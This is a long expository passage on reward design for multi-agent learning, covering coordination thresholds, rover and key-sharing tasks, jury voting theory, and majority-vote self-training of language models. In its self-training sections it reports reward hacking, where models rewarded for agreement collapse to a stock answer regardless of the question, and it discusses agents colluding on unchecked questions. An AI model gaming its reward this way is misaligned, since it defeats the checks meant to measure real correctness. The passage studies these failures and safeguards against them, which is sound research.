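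The payoffs help to explain the difference. Suppose a student is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one or the other. Choosing 1 always earns \$0.70. Choosing 7 earns \$1.30 if all the others choose 7 and \$0.10 if anyone doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. The student therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in one partner in a pair, but more than 95 per cent confident in each of 14 people in a group of 15 (a calculation from the payoffs, not a reported result).

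Group size probably wasn't the only cause. The pairs had already played in large groups, and someone with a fixed partner can choose a high number for a few rounds and wait for the other to follow. Pairs that changed partners every round settled on 7 less reliably. Still, the students' groups failed even though the payoff table was in front of them and they didn't need to discover by accident that high effort paid. A designer therefore can't assume that a team will complete a unanimous event once its agents know what the event is.

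### Rovers that must observe a target together

Researchers often study thresholds with the multi-rover task, in which simulated rovers search a flat area for points of interest. A point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it at the same time, so a group that is one rover short earns nothing for that point. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the team's reward is the percentage of points it has observed by the end of the run. The rovers aren't told the minimum and have to infer it from the reward.

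Khadka and colleagues compared several learning methods with the minimum number of rovers needed at a target set at one, three and seven. The standard methods got worse quickly once the minimum rose above three. The researchers reasonably attribute this decline entirely to the harder team objective, pointing out that a higher minimum doesn't make the targets harder to see or reach.

Giving the rovers an extra reward for being close to a target didn't solve the problem, even though the researchers tried several ways of weighting it against the team reward. When observing a target required at least three rovers, those trained on the combined reward learned to reach targets but not to go in groups of three. In one example, some rovers went after targets alone while others moved about at random, and the team observed nothing.

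The researchers' own method, MERL, uses the two rewards in separate processes. One trains rovers only to get close to targets. The other keeps a population of ten teams, ranks them by the team reward alone, and builds the next generation mainly from the best ones. Periodically, the rovers from the first process enter this population as a new team. With a minimum of three, a MERL team split into two groups of three and observed three of the four points. The method also made progress with a minimum of seven.

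Selecting whole teams probably helps because it doesn't require working out which rover raised the score. If six rovers happen to meet at a target, their team scores well and all six are likely to survive together. They still have to meet once, which is more likely when they can already navigate.

Another way to produce more meetings is to reward exploration. A common method pays each agent for observations unlike those it has already made. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, argue that agents exploring individually tend to search the same areas as their teammates. Their reward, CCL for short, takes into account what the rest of the team is observing. For rover $i$ at step $t$, it starts from

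$$\log p(o^i_t \mid o^{-i}_t) \;-\; \log p(o^i_{t-1} \mid o^{-i}_t)$$

where $o^i_t$ is the rover's current observation and $o^{-i}_t$ stands for its teammates' current observations. The second term is the counterfactual. It swaps in the rover's previous observation, as if that rover had stood still while the others moved. The program estimates both terms by counting similar observations in a memory of the run.

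The hardest setting had one distant target, which required every rover in a team of three to six to be there. The score could only be 0 or 1. Teams trained with the individual exploration reward failed to observe the target, while CCL teams learned to. In an easier setting with two targets and twice as many rovers as one target needed, individual exploration did moderately well and CCL did better.

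It is less clear why CCL works. Aydeniz and colleagues say that a rover earns more when its observation fits what its teammates are doing. But their published algorithm reverses the sign of the difference before using it as a reward, which seems to favour unusual observations. They also multiply the exploration reward by a target's value when a rover comes within range, so a rover can earn something for arriving alone. Their experiments compare CCL with individual exploration and with a mixture of the two, so they don't show whether CCL would beat MERL. The researchers also expect CCL's estimates to become less accurate as teams grow, which is a drawback when thresholds are high.

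### A key left for another agent

Requiring every agent to succeed can cause problems even when the agents act at different times. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces the Manitokan task, in which two agents share a small grid with one key and two locked doors. Each agent gets a reward for opening its own door. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent also gets a collective reward equal to the two door rewards combined. To earn the collective reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it so that the other can pick it up.

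An agent sees only the nine squares around it. When it finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has used and dropped the key or nobody has touched it yet. The researchers call the dropped key a "hidden gift". They named the task after Manitokan, a practice in which Indigenous peoples of the North American plains left goods at effigies for others to use.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, several of them designed for teams, and ran each one ten times. In the basic task, every method ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Random agents regularly dropped the key by chance, whereas several trained teams stopped dropping it altogether. Some methods still earned more reward than random agents because they learned to open one door.

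The hidden gift may not be the only cause of the failure. Three of the team methods build on Q-learning, and a basic form of Q-learning couldn't get above 50 per cent success even in a version with one agent, one key and one door. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, did better on the single-agent version, so their failure with two agents is stronger evidence that sharing the key was the problem.

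When each agent was shown its own last action, the simplest policy-gradient method opened both doors much more often than random agents did, although its success rate varied a lot. The last action gave the agents a form of memory, so they could connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't help, and the team methods that the researchers tried still failed when agents were shown their last actions.

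The researchers then changed the reward for the agents that had succeeded:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A single bonus for dropping the key after opening one's door | Joint success rose faster |
| A penalty for each step spent holding the key after opening one's door | Agents avoided the key |
| Small random rewards added around the usual ones | Joint success fell sharply |
| Door rewards only | No joint success |
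| Collective reward only | Much less joint success |

The bonus and the penalty were both meant to make agents let go of the key, but only the bonus worked. An agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the key promptly or by never picking it up, and never picking it up is easier to learn. Only an agent that has already opened its door can earn the bonus. The program gives the bonus once, so an agent can't collect it repeatedly by picking up the key and dropping it again.

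The last two results show that the agents needed both of the original rewards. An agent given only the collective reward gets no feedback until both doors are open, and one given only the door rewards has no reason to give up the key.

### Choosing a threshold and helping a team reach it

Some thresholds come from the task itself. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes the planning software for CADRE, a three-rover lunar mission. During exploration, each rover can drive even if another can't. For measurements in formation, the software schedules a drive only if every participating rover is ready, and a conflict during the drive makes the other rovers stop too. A scoring rule that counted a formation drive with a rover missing would reward a measurement that the mission can't use.

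CADRE's planner also has alternative plans for different subsets of the three rovers, so "every participating rover" doesn't have to mean all three. A scoring rule could similarly require every working agent to take part, so that one broken agent doesn't stop the group from scoring. The program would have to decide which agents are working, because agents that could withdraw themselves from the count might learn to shrink the group until unanimity was easy.

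The number of agents may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) uses a hunt in which predators differ in strength. A prey with a strength of 5 can be caught only by predators whose combined strength is at least 5, and a failed attempt incurs a penalty for the whole team. Three predators of strength 1 and one of strength 2 must all attack together, but one of strength 3 and one of strength 2 could catch it without help. This rule reflects tasks like lifting better than a fixed number of agents would, but the agents have to know how strong their partners are. In the paper's experiments, giving agents this information improved their performance with new combinations of familiar teammates, but slightly reduced it when some teammates were of a type they had never met in training.

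If the task doesn't dictate a number, the simplest way to help is to **lower the threshold**. Requiring ten lights instead of twelve gives an untrained group far more successes to learn from, and a reliable group loses fewer points to single mistakes. But a group that always gets ten lights right has no reason to fix the other two. A lower threshold also lets a group score more by chance. If each point requires the opposite state from the last, twelve agents tossing coins would average about 0.05 points in 100 rounds under unanimity and about 2.4 if ten were enough. A designer who lowers the threshold needs to compare scores with the new chance baseline.

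**A time window** keeps the required number of agents but relaxes the timing. Suppose three rovers each pass a target once, at a random step in a 50-step run. The chance that all three pass at the same step is one in 2,500. If the rule accepts three passes within any ten consecutive steps, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. This suits tasks in which each agent makes a separate, lasting contribution, such as taking a photograph. If agents have to hold something up together, a window is unsuitable because it would reward them for lifting at different times.

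A time window can remove the need to coordinate. If each light only has to be on at some point in the last ten rounds, twelve agents that each toss a coin every round to set their light on or off will meet the condition about 99 per cent of the time.

In some tasks, agents can wait for each other instead. *MAWAM* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, calls a task partially synchronous if one robot only has to hold something steady while its partner works. If the partner is late, the first robot has to wait longer, but the delay doesn't ruin the attempt. When a task allows this, a designer can let agents that arrive early wait in position and still require all of them to be there for the event to count.

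**Raising the threshold during training** leaves the final scoring rule unchanged. Rockefeller and colleagues trained 30 rovers on a map with eight targets, each of which needed six rovers at once. Teams that trained on this rule from the start scored zero. For other teams, the researchers started the requirement at one rover and raised it in steps, reaching six after 2,000 generations. On the full task, these teams averaged 9 points with a shared team reward and 14 with a difference reward, which credits each rover with what its presence adds to the team's score.

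Rovers may get used to working alone while the task requires only one of them, and then have to unlearn the habit. In this experiment, they adapted well enough to score, but the researchers wrote the schedule by hand for each task, and another task might need a different one. The designer also has to be able to change the requirement, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible with real equipment.

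Rockefeller and colleagues got almost the same results without changing the threshold. They required six rovers throughout but started with a map one-fifth as wide and enlarged it in stages. Those teams averaged 10 points with the shared reward and 14 with the difference reward. Early accidental successes may therefore matter more than practising in smaller groups, and a designer who can't change the threshold may be able to start the agents closer together instead.

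## Scoring agreement as a sign of being right

In the synchronisation task, the objective was to get every light into the same state. Designers also reward agreement when they want a correct answer but have no answer key. For example, several agents might judge whether a proof is valid and score a point when all or most of them return the same verdict. The score then measures correctness only as well as agreement predicts it.

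### When agreement is evidence

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Suppose three agents independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time, and with eleven agents this rises to 92 per cent. If $p$ is 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time, and with eleven agents this falls to 25 per cent. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, describes this pattern. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is better than chance, and less likely if each is worse. When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be correct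 even if each agent is right only 30 per cent of the time, provided the errors are scattered.

The same holds when the votes are repeated answers from one language model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of such a vote into two parts. One comes from drawing too few answers, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. The other arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and drawing more answers does not reduce it.

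Independence matters as much as accuracy. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and three independent agents with $p = 0.7$ all agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time. If two of them simply copy the third, they always agree but are right only 70 per cent of the time.

A reward for agreement pushes agents towards copying each other or, worse, giving the same answer whatever the evidence. Three honest agents with $p = 0.7$ agree in only 37 per cent of cases. If they always say "yes", they agree every time and are right half the time. Honest answering is still an equilibrium, because an agent's own evidence is its best guide to what two honest partners will say. But always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and its expected reward is almost three times as high. Like the round-number convention for lights, this convention is easiest to reach when all the agents share one policy.

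### A juror who assumes her vote decides

Agents that care only about the right answer can also undermine a unanimity rule. The best-known argument for this concerns juries. People often defend unanimous verdicts because they protect the innocent, even though they free more of the guilty. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue that if jurors vote strategically, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely.

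In a hypothetical example, twelve jurors vote in secret on a defendant who is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror has a private clue that is right 80 per cent of the time, and wants to convict only if the defendant is at least 90 per cent likely to be guilty. The defendant is acquitted unless all twelve vote guilty.

A juror may have a clue that suggests innocence. If anyone else votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does, so her vote matters only when the other eleven all vote guilty. If they voted according to their clues, there are then eleven clues for guilt and one against. Her clue cancels one of theirs, and each of the remaining ten multiplies the odds of guilt by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The odds are then $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so she should vote guilty despite her own clue.

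Every other juror can reason in the same way. But if they all voted guilty regardless, their eleven votes would tell her nothing, and she should go back to following her clue. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors whose clue suggests guilt always vote guilty, and the others do so with a probability $s$ that leaves them exactly 90 per cent sure of guilt when their vote decides:

$$\left(\frac{0.8 + 0.2s}{0.2 + 0.8s}\right)^{11} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

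This gives $s \approx 0.58$. The table compares the outcome with two alternatives (calculations from the example, not reported results).

| Rule and voting | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12, jurors follow their clues | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 of 12, strategic jurors | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12, jurors follow their clues | 0.4% | 2% |

In the seven-of-twelve case, following the clue is also the best strategy. A juror whose vote decides the verdict faces six guilty votes and five for acquittal. Those votes nearly balance, so her own clue determines which vote is best.

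In this example, larger strategic juries convict slightly more innocent defendants under the unanimity rule: about 0.5 per cent with six members, 0.7 per cent with twelve, and close to 0.8 per cent with very many. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later theoretical paper, calls the error rate's failure to approach zero the "Jury Paradox". But unanimity isn't always worse. If the clues are right only 70 per cent of the time, the strategic unanimous jury convicts about 0.5 per cent of innocent defendants, while an eight-of-twelve rule, under which jurors can safely follow their clues, convicts 0.9 per cent.

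*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether people vote this way by giving groups of three or six a similar problem, under majority rule or unanimity and with or without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But wrongful convictions were less common under unanimity than under majority rule, so the experiment supports the theory's account of how individuals reason better than its warning about verdicts.

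Another reply is that real juries differ from the model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds mistrials and communication to it. If a split jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal, a juror's vote also matters when the other eleven want to acquit, and voting guilty against her own clue could then block a correct acquittal. Discussion helps more directly. If the jurors in the example honestly shared their clues before voting, they would all want to convict whenever seven or more clues pointed to guilt, and the unanimous jury would be just as accurate as the seven-of-twelve jury.

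That depends on the jurors being honest, and jurors who disagree about how much doubt is acceptable have a reason to slant what they report. Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen in *Judging the Jury Vote* as doubting that a unanimity rule promotes discussion as well as some people have thought. A designer of a multi-agent system can avoid part of the problem by having each agent report its evidence to a program that combines the reports, so that no agent has to guess when its vote will count.

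### Training a model on its own majority

Unlike the jurors, who wanted the right verdict, an agent trained on agreement does not aim to be right unless another part of its reward encourages it. Researchers have tested this on language models many times.

In test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, the voters are repeated answers from one model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, build the reward as follows:

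1. The model writes 64 answers to a question that has no answer key.
2. A program extracts the final result from each and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Of the 64 answers, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The algorithm updates the model, and the next vote uses the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same test. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

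| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and on MATH-500 Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to a version trained on the correct answers. Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers rather than better reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after, with a limit of 3,072. Before training, it probably reached the limit on many problems it could have solved.

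A simple model explains why the method can help or harm. Suppose training makes the model give its most common answer to each question every time. On 70 of 100 questions, the right answer is the most common and appears 60 per cent of the time. On the other 30, a wrong answer leads and the right one appears 30 per cent of the time. Average accuracy starts at 51 per cent and rises to 70, although the model now never solves the last 30 questions. If the proportions are reversed, accuracy falls from 39 per cent to 30. (These are illustrative numbers.)

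Zuo and colleagues' results are better than would be possible under this model. On AMC, an easier set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote. What it learned on some questions must have helped on others, which improved the later votes. The gains were smaller where the language model was weaker to begin with, falling from 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest.

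The researchers also explain how a wrong majority label can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of individual rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the wrong label too, and correctly received 0. However, the 92 per cent figure makes the method look better than it is, because when the label is wrong, every answer that earns a 1 is also wrong, and training makes those answers more likely.

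### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. When two answers are close in probability, chance also affects which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions and found that a few early votes often determine the winner. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the sets they kept training, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

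Rewarding agreement can make a model stick to one answer for each question. It can also make the model give the same answer to every question, because all the questions share one set of model parameters and this is the surest way to make 32 answers agree.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched its own majority vote. They used DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, for training and tested the model on three other sets. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when they trained with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem.

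Other models have failed in similar ways:

- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science questions and collapsed after 500 steps, as its outputs converged on one. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model in their comparison improved under a majority reward.
- In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a collapsed model favoured the same letter on all 64 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 12 per cent, where guessing among ten options would give 10.
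- In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on its own majority answers about charts. On types of chart left out of training, accuracy fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points in all five runs while the model grew more consistent.

Sometimes accuracy only stalls. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and found that agreement rose much faster than it did in training with true answers. Agreement soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

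These results are compatible with the gains from TTRL. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on TTRL, compared rewards that a model derives from its own answers. Accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. They conclude that these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when its confidence matches its accuracy. They also conclude that the timing of the collapse depends more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Most of the models they tested are small by current standards. A stronger model's majority answer would be correct more often at the start, but a unanimous wrong answer would still receive the full reward.

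### Asking different agents

Debate between agents is one attempt to get a better signal than a plain vote. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model to prefer reasoning that led to the majority answer. Their best method raised the accuracy of the group's final vote from 32.8 to 59.7 per cent for Llama 8B on MATH.

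Results depended on how the training used the majority. When the same model was trained simply to imitate the majority's answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, group accuracy fell from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent. In Samanta and colleagues' method, the consensus comes from debates before the training step, so the model can't raise its reward during that step by shifting the consensus. But the debaters are copies of one model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

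Different models should share fewer mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which of a model's solutions to train it on. The figures are changes in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Keep solutions that match | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 |
| The consensus of other models | +4.5 |
| The true answer | +5.5 |

The panel of other models captured most of the benefit of an answer key, but the same training lowered accuracy elsewhere, by 1.3 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on GPQA. The procedure selects solutions and then fine-tunes on them, so it doesn't show what would happen if all the models on the panel were trained for a long time to agree with each other. That training would reward them for becoming alike.

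### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to monitor accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on this set as on the other tests, so stopping at that peak kept performance on those tests close to its best. Early stopping avoids the collapse, but it gives up any further gains that training on true answers would have brought. On DAPO, peak accuracy was about 75 per cent of the final accuracy from training on true answers.

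The same researchers took majority answers from the original model once and used them as fixed labels for training. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. A wrong label stays wrong, but the model can no longer shift the labels towards whichever answers are easiest to repeat.

Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse over three passes through the data, even when the researchers chose the questions by how often the majority answer appeared, without using true answers. He and colleagues found that training on small datasets also avoids it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because the model soon settles on one answer per question and has little left to learn from, as happened in their runs on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Using easier or fewer questions keeps a model from giving the same answer to everything, but it doesn't correct the mistakes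 the model has already settled on.

After Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning, a majority reward improved its mathematics. Additional training on mathematical text made the gain larger. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a stricter form of voting that rewards only a strong consensus and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the strongest comparable one in 24 of 30 settings. Neither method can detect when a model's answers strongly agree but are wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science problems, agreement among a few answers did not show which questions voting would help with. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond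 Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same criticism of such safeguards, whose reward still depends on the model's own answers.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers, which can keep a popular wrong answer from becoming the label. This works only for questions that a tool can check, and the designer may not need the vote for those.

A designer could also mix questions with known answers into the reward itself. A calculation suggests how many it would take. Suppose honest answers match the majority 60 per cent of the time and are correct 70 per cent of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer matches every time and is correct 10 per cent of the time. If a share $h$ of questions is scored against the key and the rest by agreement, honest answering earns more when

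$$0.6(1-h) + 0.7h > (1-h) + 0.1h, \quad \text{that is, when } h > 0.4.$$

If only 5 per cent of questions are checked, each checked question would have to count about 13 times as much as an unchecked one. The agents must also be unable to tell which questions are checked, or they could answer those honestly and collude on the rest.

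## Deciding which agents are paid

After a group completes an event, the scoring rule determines each agent's reward. Suppose a capture is worth 12 points and requires four hunters, one on each side of the prey. Four members of a six-agent team make the capture while the fifth stands nearby and the sixth wanders on the far side of the map. Four simple rules would reward them as follows.

| Rule | Last hunter to close in | Each of the other three blockers | Hunter nearby | Hunter far away |
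|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split among the whole team | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay only the agent that finishes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split among all within a radius | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Pay each what its absence would have cost | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule, a shared reward, includes a distant hunter that had nothing to do with the capture. The second rewards only the last hunter to arrive and gives nothing to the three others whose help was essential. Each hunter then does best by arriving last, so they may all hold back. The radius rule excludes the distant hunter but rewards a nearby bystander as much as a hunter that blocks the prey. The last rule rewards only the four hunters whose absence would have left a gap. However, it gives each of them the full 12 points for the event, 48 in total, so the agents' rewards no longer add up to the team's score.

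A designer can also give every agent the full 12 points, so an extra agent doesn't reduce what the others receive, as it would under a split.

### When company is welcome, neutral or costly

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, changed only this part of the rule to see how it affected communication. Their predators have limited vision and search a grid for stationary prey. A predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, then stays there and earns a reward at every step until the episode ends. The reward depends on $n$, the number of predators that have reached the prey.

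| Rule | Reward to each predator | With $n=1$ | With $n=2$ | With $n=5$ | Total with $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | $0.05n$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Mixed | $0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Competitive | $0.05/n$ | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor that would make the mixed rule pay zero, but the text gives 0.05.)

A predator already on the prey gains 0.05 per step from each newcomer under the cooperative rule and nothing under the mixed rule. Under the competitive rule, it loses half its reward when the second predator arrives, but only 0.0025 per step when the fifth does. The first predator to find the prey therefore has by far the most to lose from telling the others. Every predator still benefits from reaching the prey under this rule, since even the fifth to arrive goes from losing 0.05 per step to earning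 0.01.

At each step, the predators could choose whether to share their internal state with the group. On a 5-by-5 grid, they shared almost all the time under the cooperative rule, some of the time under the mixed rule and rarely under the competitive one. The competitive predators communicated while searching, when information from others could help them, and stopped once they reached the prey. The researchers also let the prey send messages and rewarded it for every step before a predator found it. It learned to stay silent under all three rules.

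These rewards accumulate for as long as a predator stays on the prey. This would create a dangerous loop in many tasks, but it does little harm here because the designers want predators to stay on the prey, and a predator can't leave and arrive again.

### Payment within a capture radius

In Wolfpack, the two-wolf hunting game described earlier, Leibo and colleagues reward every wolf within a capture radius when either wolf touches the prey. A wolf that is alone in the radius gets $r_{\text{lone}}$. If both wolves are inside it, each gets the larger reward, $r_{\text{team}}$, so a wolf can earn this reward without touching the prey itself.

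The ratio $r_{\text{team}}/r_{\text{lone}}$ determines how long it is worth waiting for a partner. If a wolf beside the prey expects its partner in $k$ steps, waiting is better for that one capture when

$$\gamma^{k}\, r_{\text{team}} > r_{\text{lone}}$$

With the default discount factor of 0.99, it is worth waiting up to 68 steps at a ratio of 2, but only 18 at a ratio of 1.2. These figures are calculations rather than reported results, and they assume that the prey stays put and the partner is certain to come.

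Leibo and colleagues trained wolves under many combinations of ratio and radius. The average number of wolves per capture rose with both. But part of the radius effect may come from the measurement. If a wolf counts as present whenever it is inside the radius, a larger radius will include more wolves even if they move as before.

The same researchers built a second game, Gathering, in which the reward is entirely individual. Two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing one leaves all the apples to the shooter for a while. After 40 million training steps, players fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removed players stayed out for longer. When apples were plentiful, players mostly left each other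 alone, even though the reward was still individual.

Leibo and colleagues built payoff tables from experiments to find out what kind of game the agents were playing. In Wolfpack, they used policies trained with a large radius and a high team reward as cooperators, and policies trained with small values of both as defectors. In Gathering, they took cooperators from settings that produced little beam use and defectors from settings that produced a lot. They then paired the policies in every combination, ran episodes until the average rewards settled, and entered the averages in a two-by-two table like the one for the stag hunt.

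Such a table quantifies the fear and greed described earlier. Fear is what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and greed is what it gains by defecting against a cooperator. The values below come from the standard textbook versions.

| Game | Fear | Greed |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Chicken | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

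Wolfpack produced all three games, depending on its settings. Most dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent does better by defecting whatever the other agent does. In Gathering, greed comes from the chance to take all the apples, and fear comes from the risk of being the player who never shoots back.

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, players in Gathering became more aggressive, while wolves in Wolfpack hunted together more. The payoffs alone would not predict this difference where both games are prisoner's dilemmas. They suggest that a larger network can learn harder behaviour, and that the harder behaviour differs between the games. In Gathering, defection is harder because hitting a moving rival takes skill, while picking apples hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, as noted earlier, the joint hunt is harder. A payment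 rule that works with one learning system may therefore fail with a more capable one, even if the payoffs stay the same.

In both games, agents also defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience, and more when they had a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards. The effect of the discount factor makes sense in Gathering, because removing a rival brings rewards only later. It is harder to explain in Wolfpack, where, going by the waiting calculation, more patient wolves should be more willing to wait for a partner. The researchers give a reason only for Gathering.

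### Individual and shared rewards in foraging

Foraging gives a cleaner comparison, because one robot can complete a delivery without help. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, from the 1990s, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and put them in matching bins. The robots learned when to use each of six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, picking up a red object or delivering a blue one. Balch compared an individual reward for the robot that made a delivery, a shared reward for all robots when any of them made a delivery, and an individual reward that also covered intermediate steps.

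Teams with either individual reward collected the most and matched the best strategy Balch had written by hand. Teams with the shared reward did worse, probably because most of a robot's rewards had little to do with its own actions. If eight robots deliver equally often, seven out of every eight rewards a robot receives are for another robot's delivery. Each of those rewards reinforces whatever the robot happened to be doing at the time, which might have been wandering with an empty gripper.

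The reward also affected how similar the robots became. Balch sorted them into groups with similar policies and calculated what he called social entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of robots in group $k$. Eight identical robots have an entropy of 0, two groups of four have an entropy of 1, and eight robots that all behave differently have an entropy of 3. The shared reward produced the most varied teams, and in foraging the more varied teams collected less.

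Varied behaviour isn't necessarily a useful division of labour. Some of the variety under the shared reward probably arose by accident, as robots learned different habits from rewards they hadn't earned. But Balch found the opposite relationship in robot soccer, where more varied teams did better. He suggests that diversity is more likely to help when a task needs several agents. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* is consistent with this. Its task required pairs of agents to work together without communicating, and teams whose members could specialise generally did at least as well as teams of identical agents.

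Communication also changes how individual and group rewards compare. Singh and colleagues used the mixed rule to train some predators on their own rewards and others on the group's average reward. The table gives the average number of steps ten predators took to finish on a 20-by-20 grid, with a limit of 80.

| | Own reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Constant communication | 50.2 | 76.5 |

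Without communication, predators trained on their own rewards and those trained on the average reward both nearly ran out of time. With communication, the first group improved greatly, but the second barely improved. The researchers saw the second group gather in one place and search from there, which is a slow way to cover a large grid. On smaller grids, the two rewards gave almost identical results once predators could communicate.

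The averaged reward did have an advantage in one task, where cars had to cross a busy set of junctions without colliding. In the hardest version, cars that couldn't communicate succeeded 47 per cent of the time with the averaged reward and 35 per cent with their own. When they could communicate, they succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the averaged reward and 72 per cent with their own. An individual reward can miss part of the objective, because it gives a car little incentive to prevent a crash between two other cars. But whether that matters seems to depend on what else the cars can learn from.

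### A delivery task with a narrow tunnel

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they can get in each other's way. A pickup earns 10 and a delivery earns 20, from a base reward of 50 each with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The individual version rewards the robot that made the pickup or delivery, and the shared version rewards the whole team.

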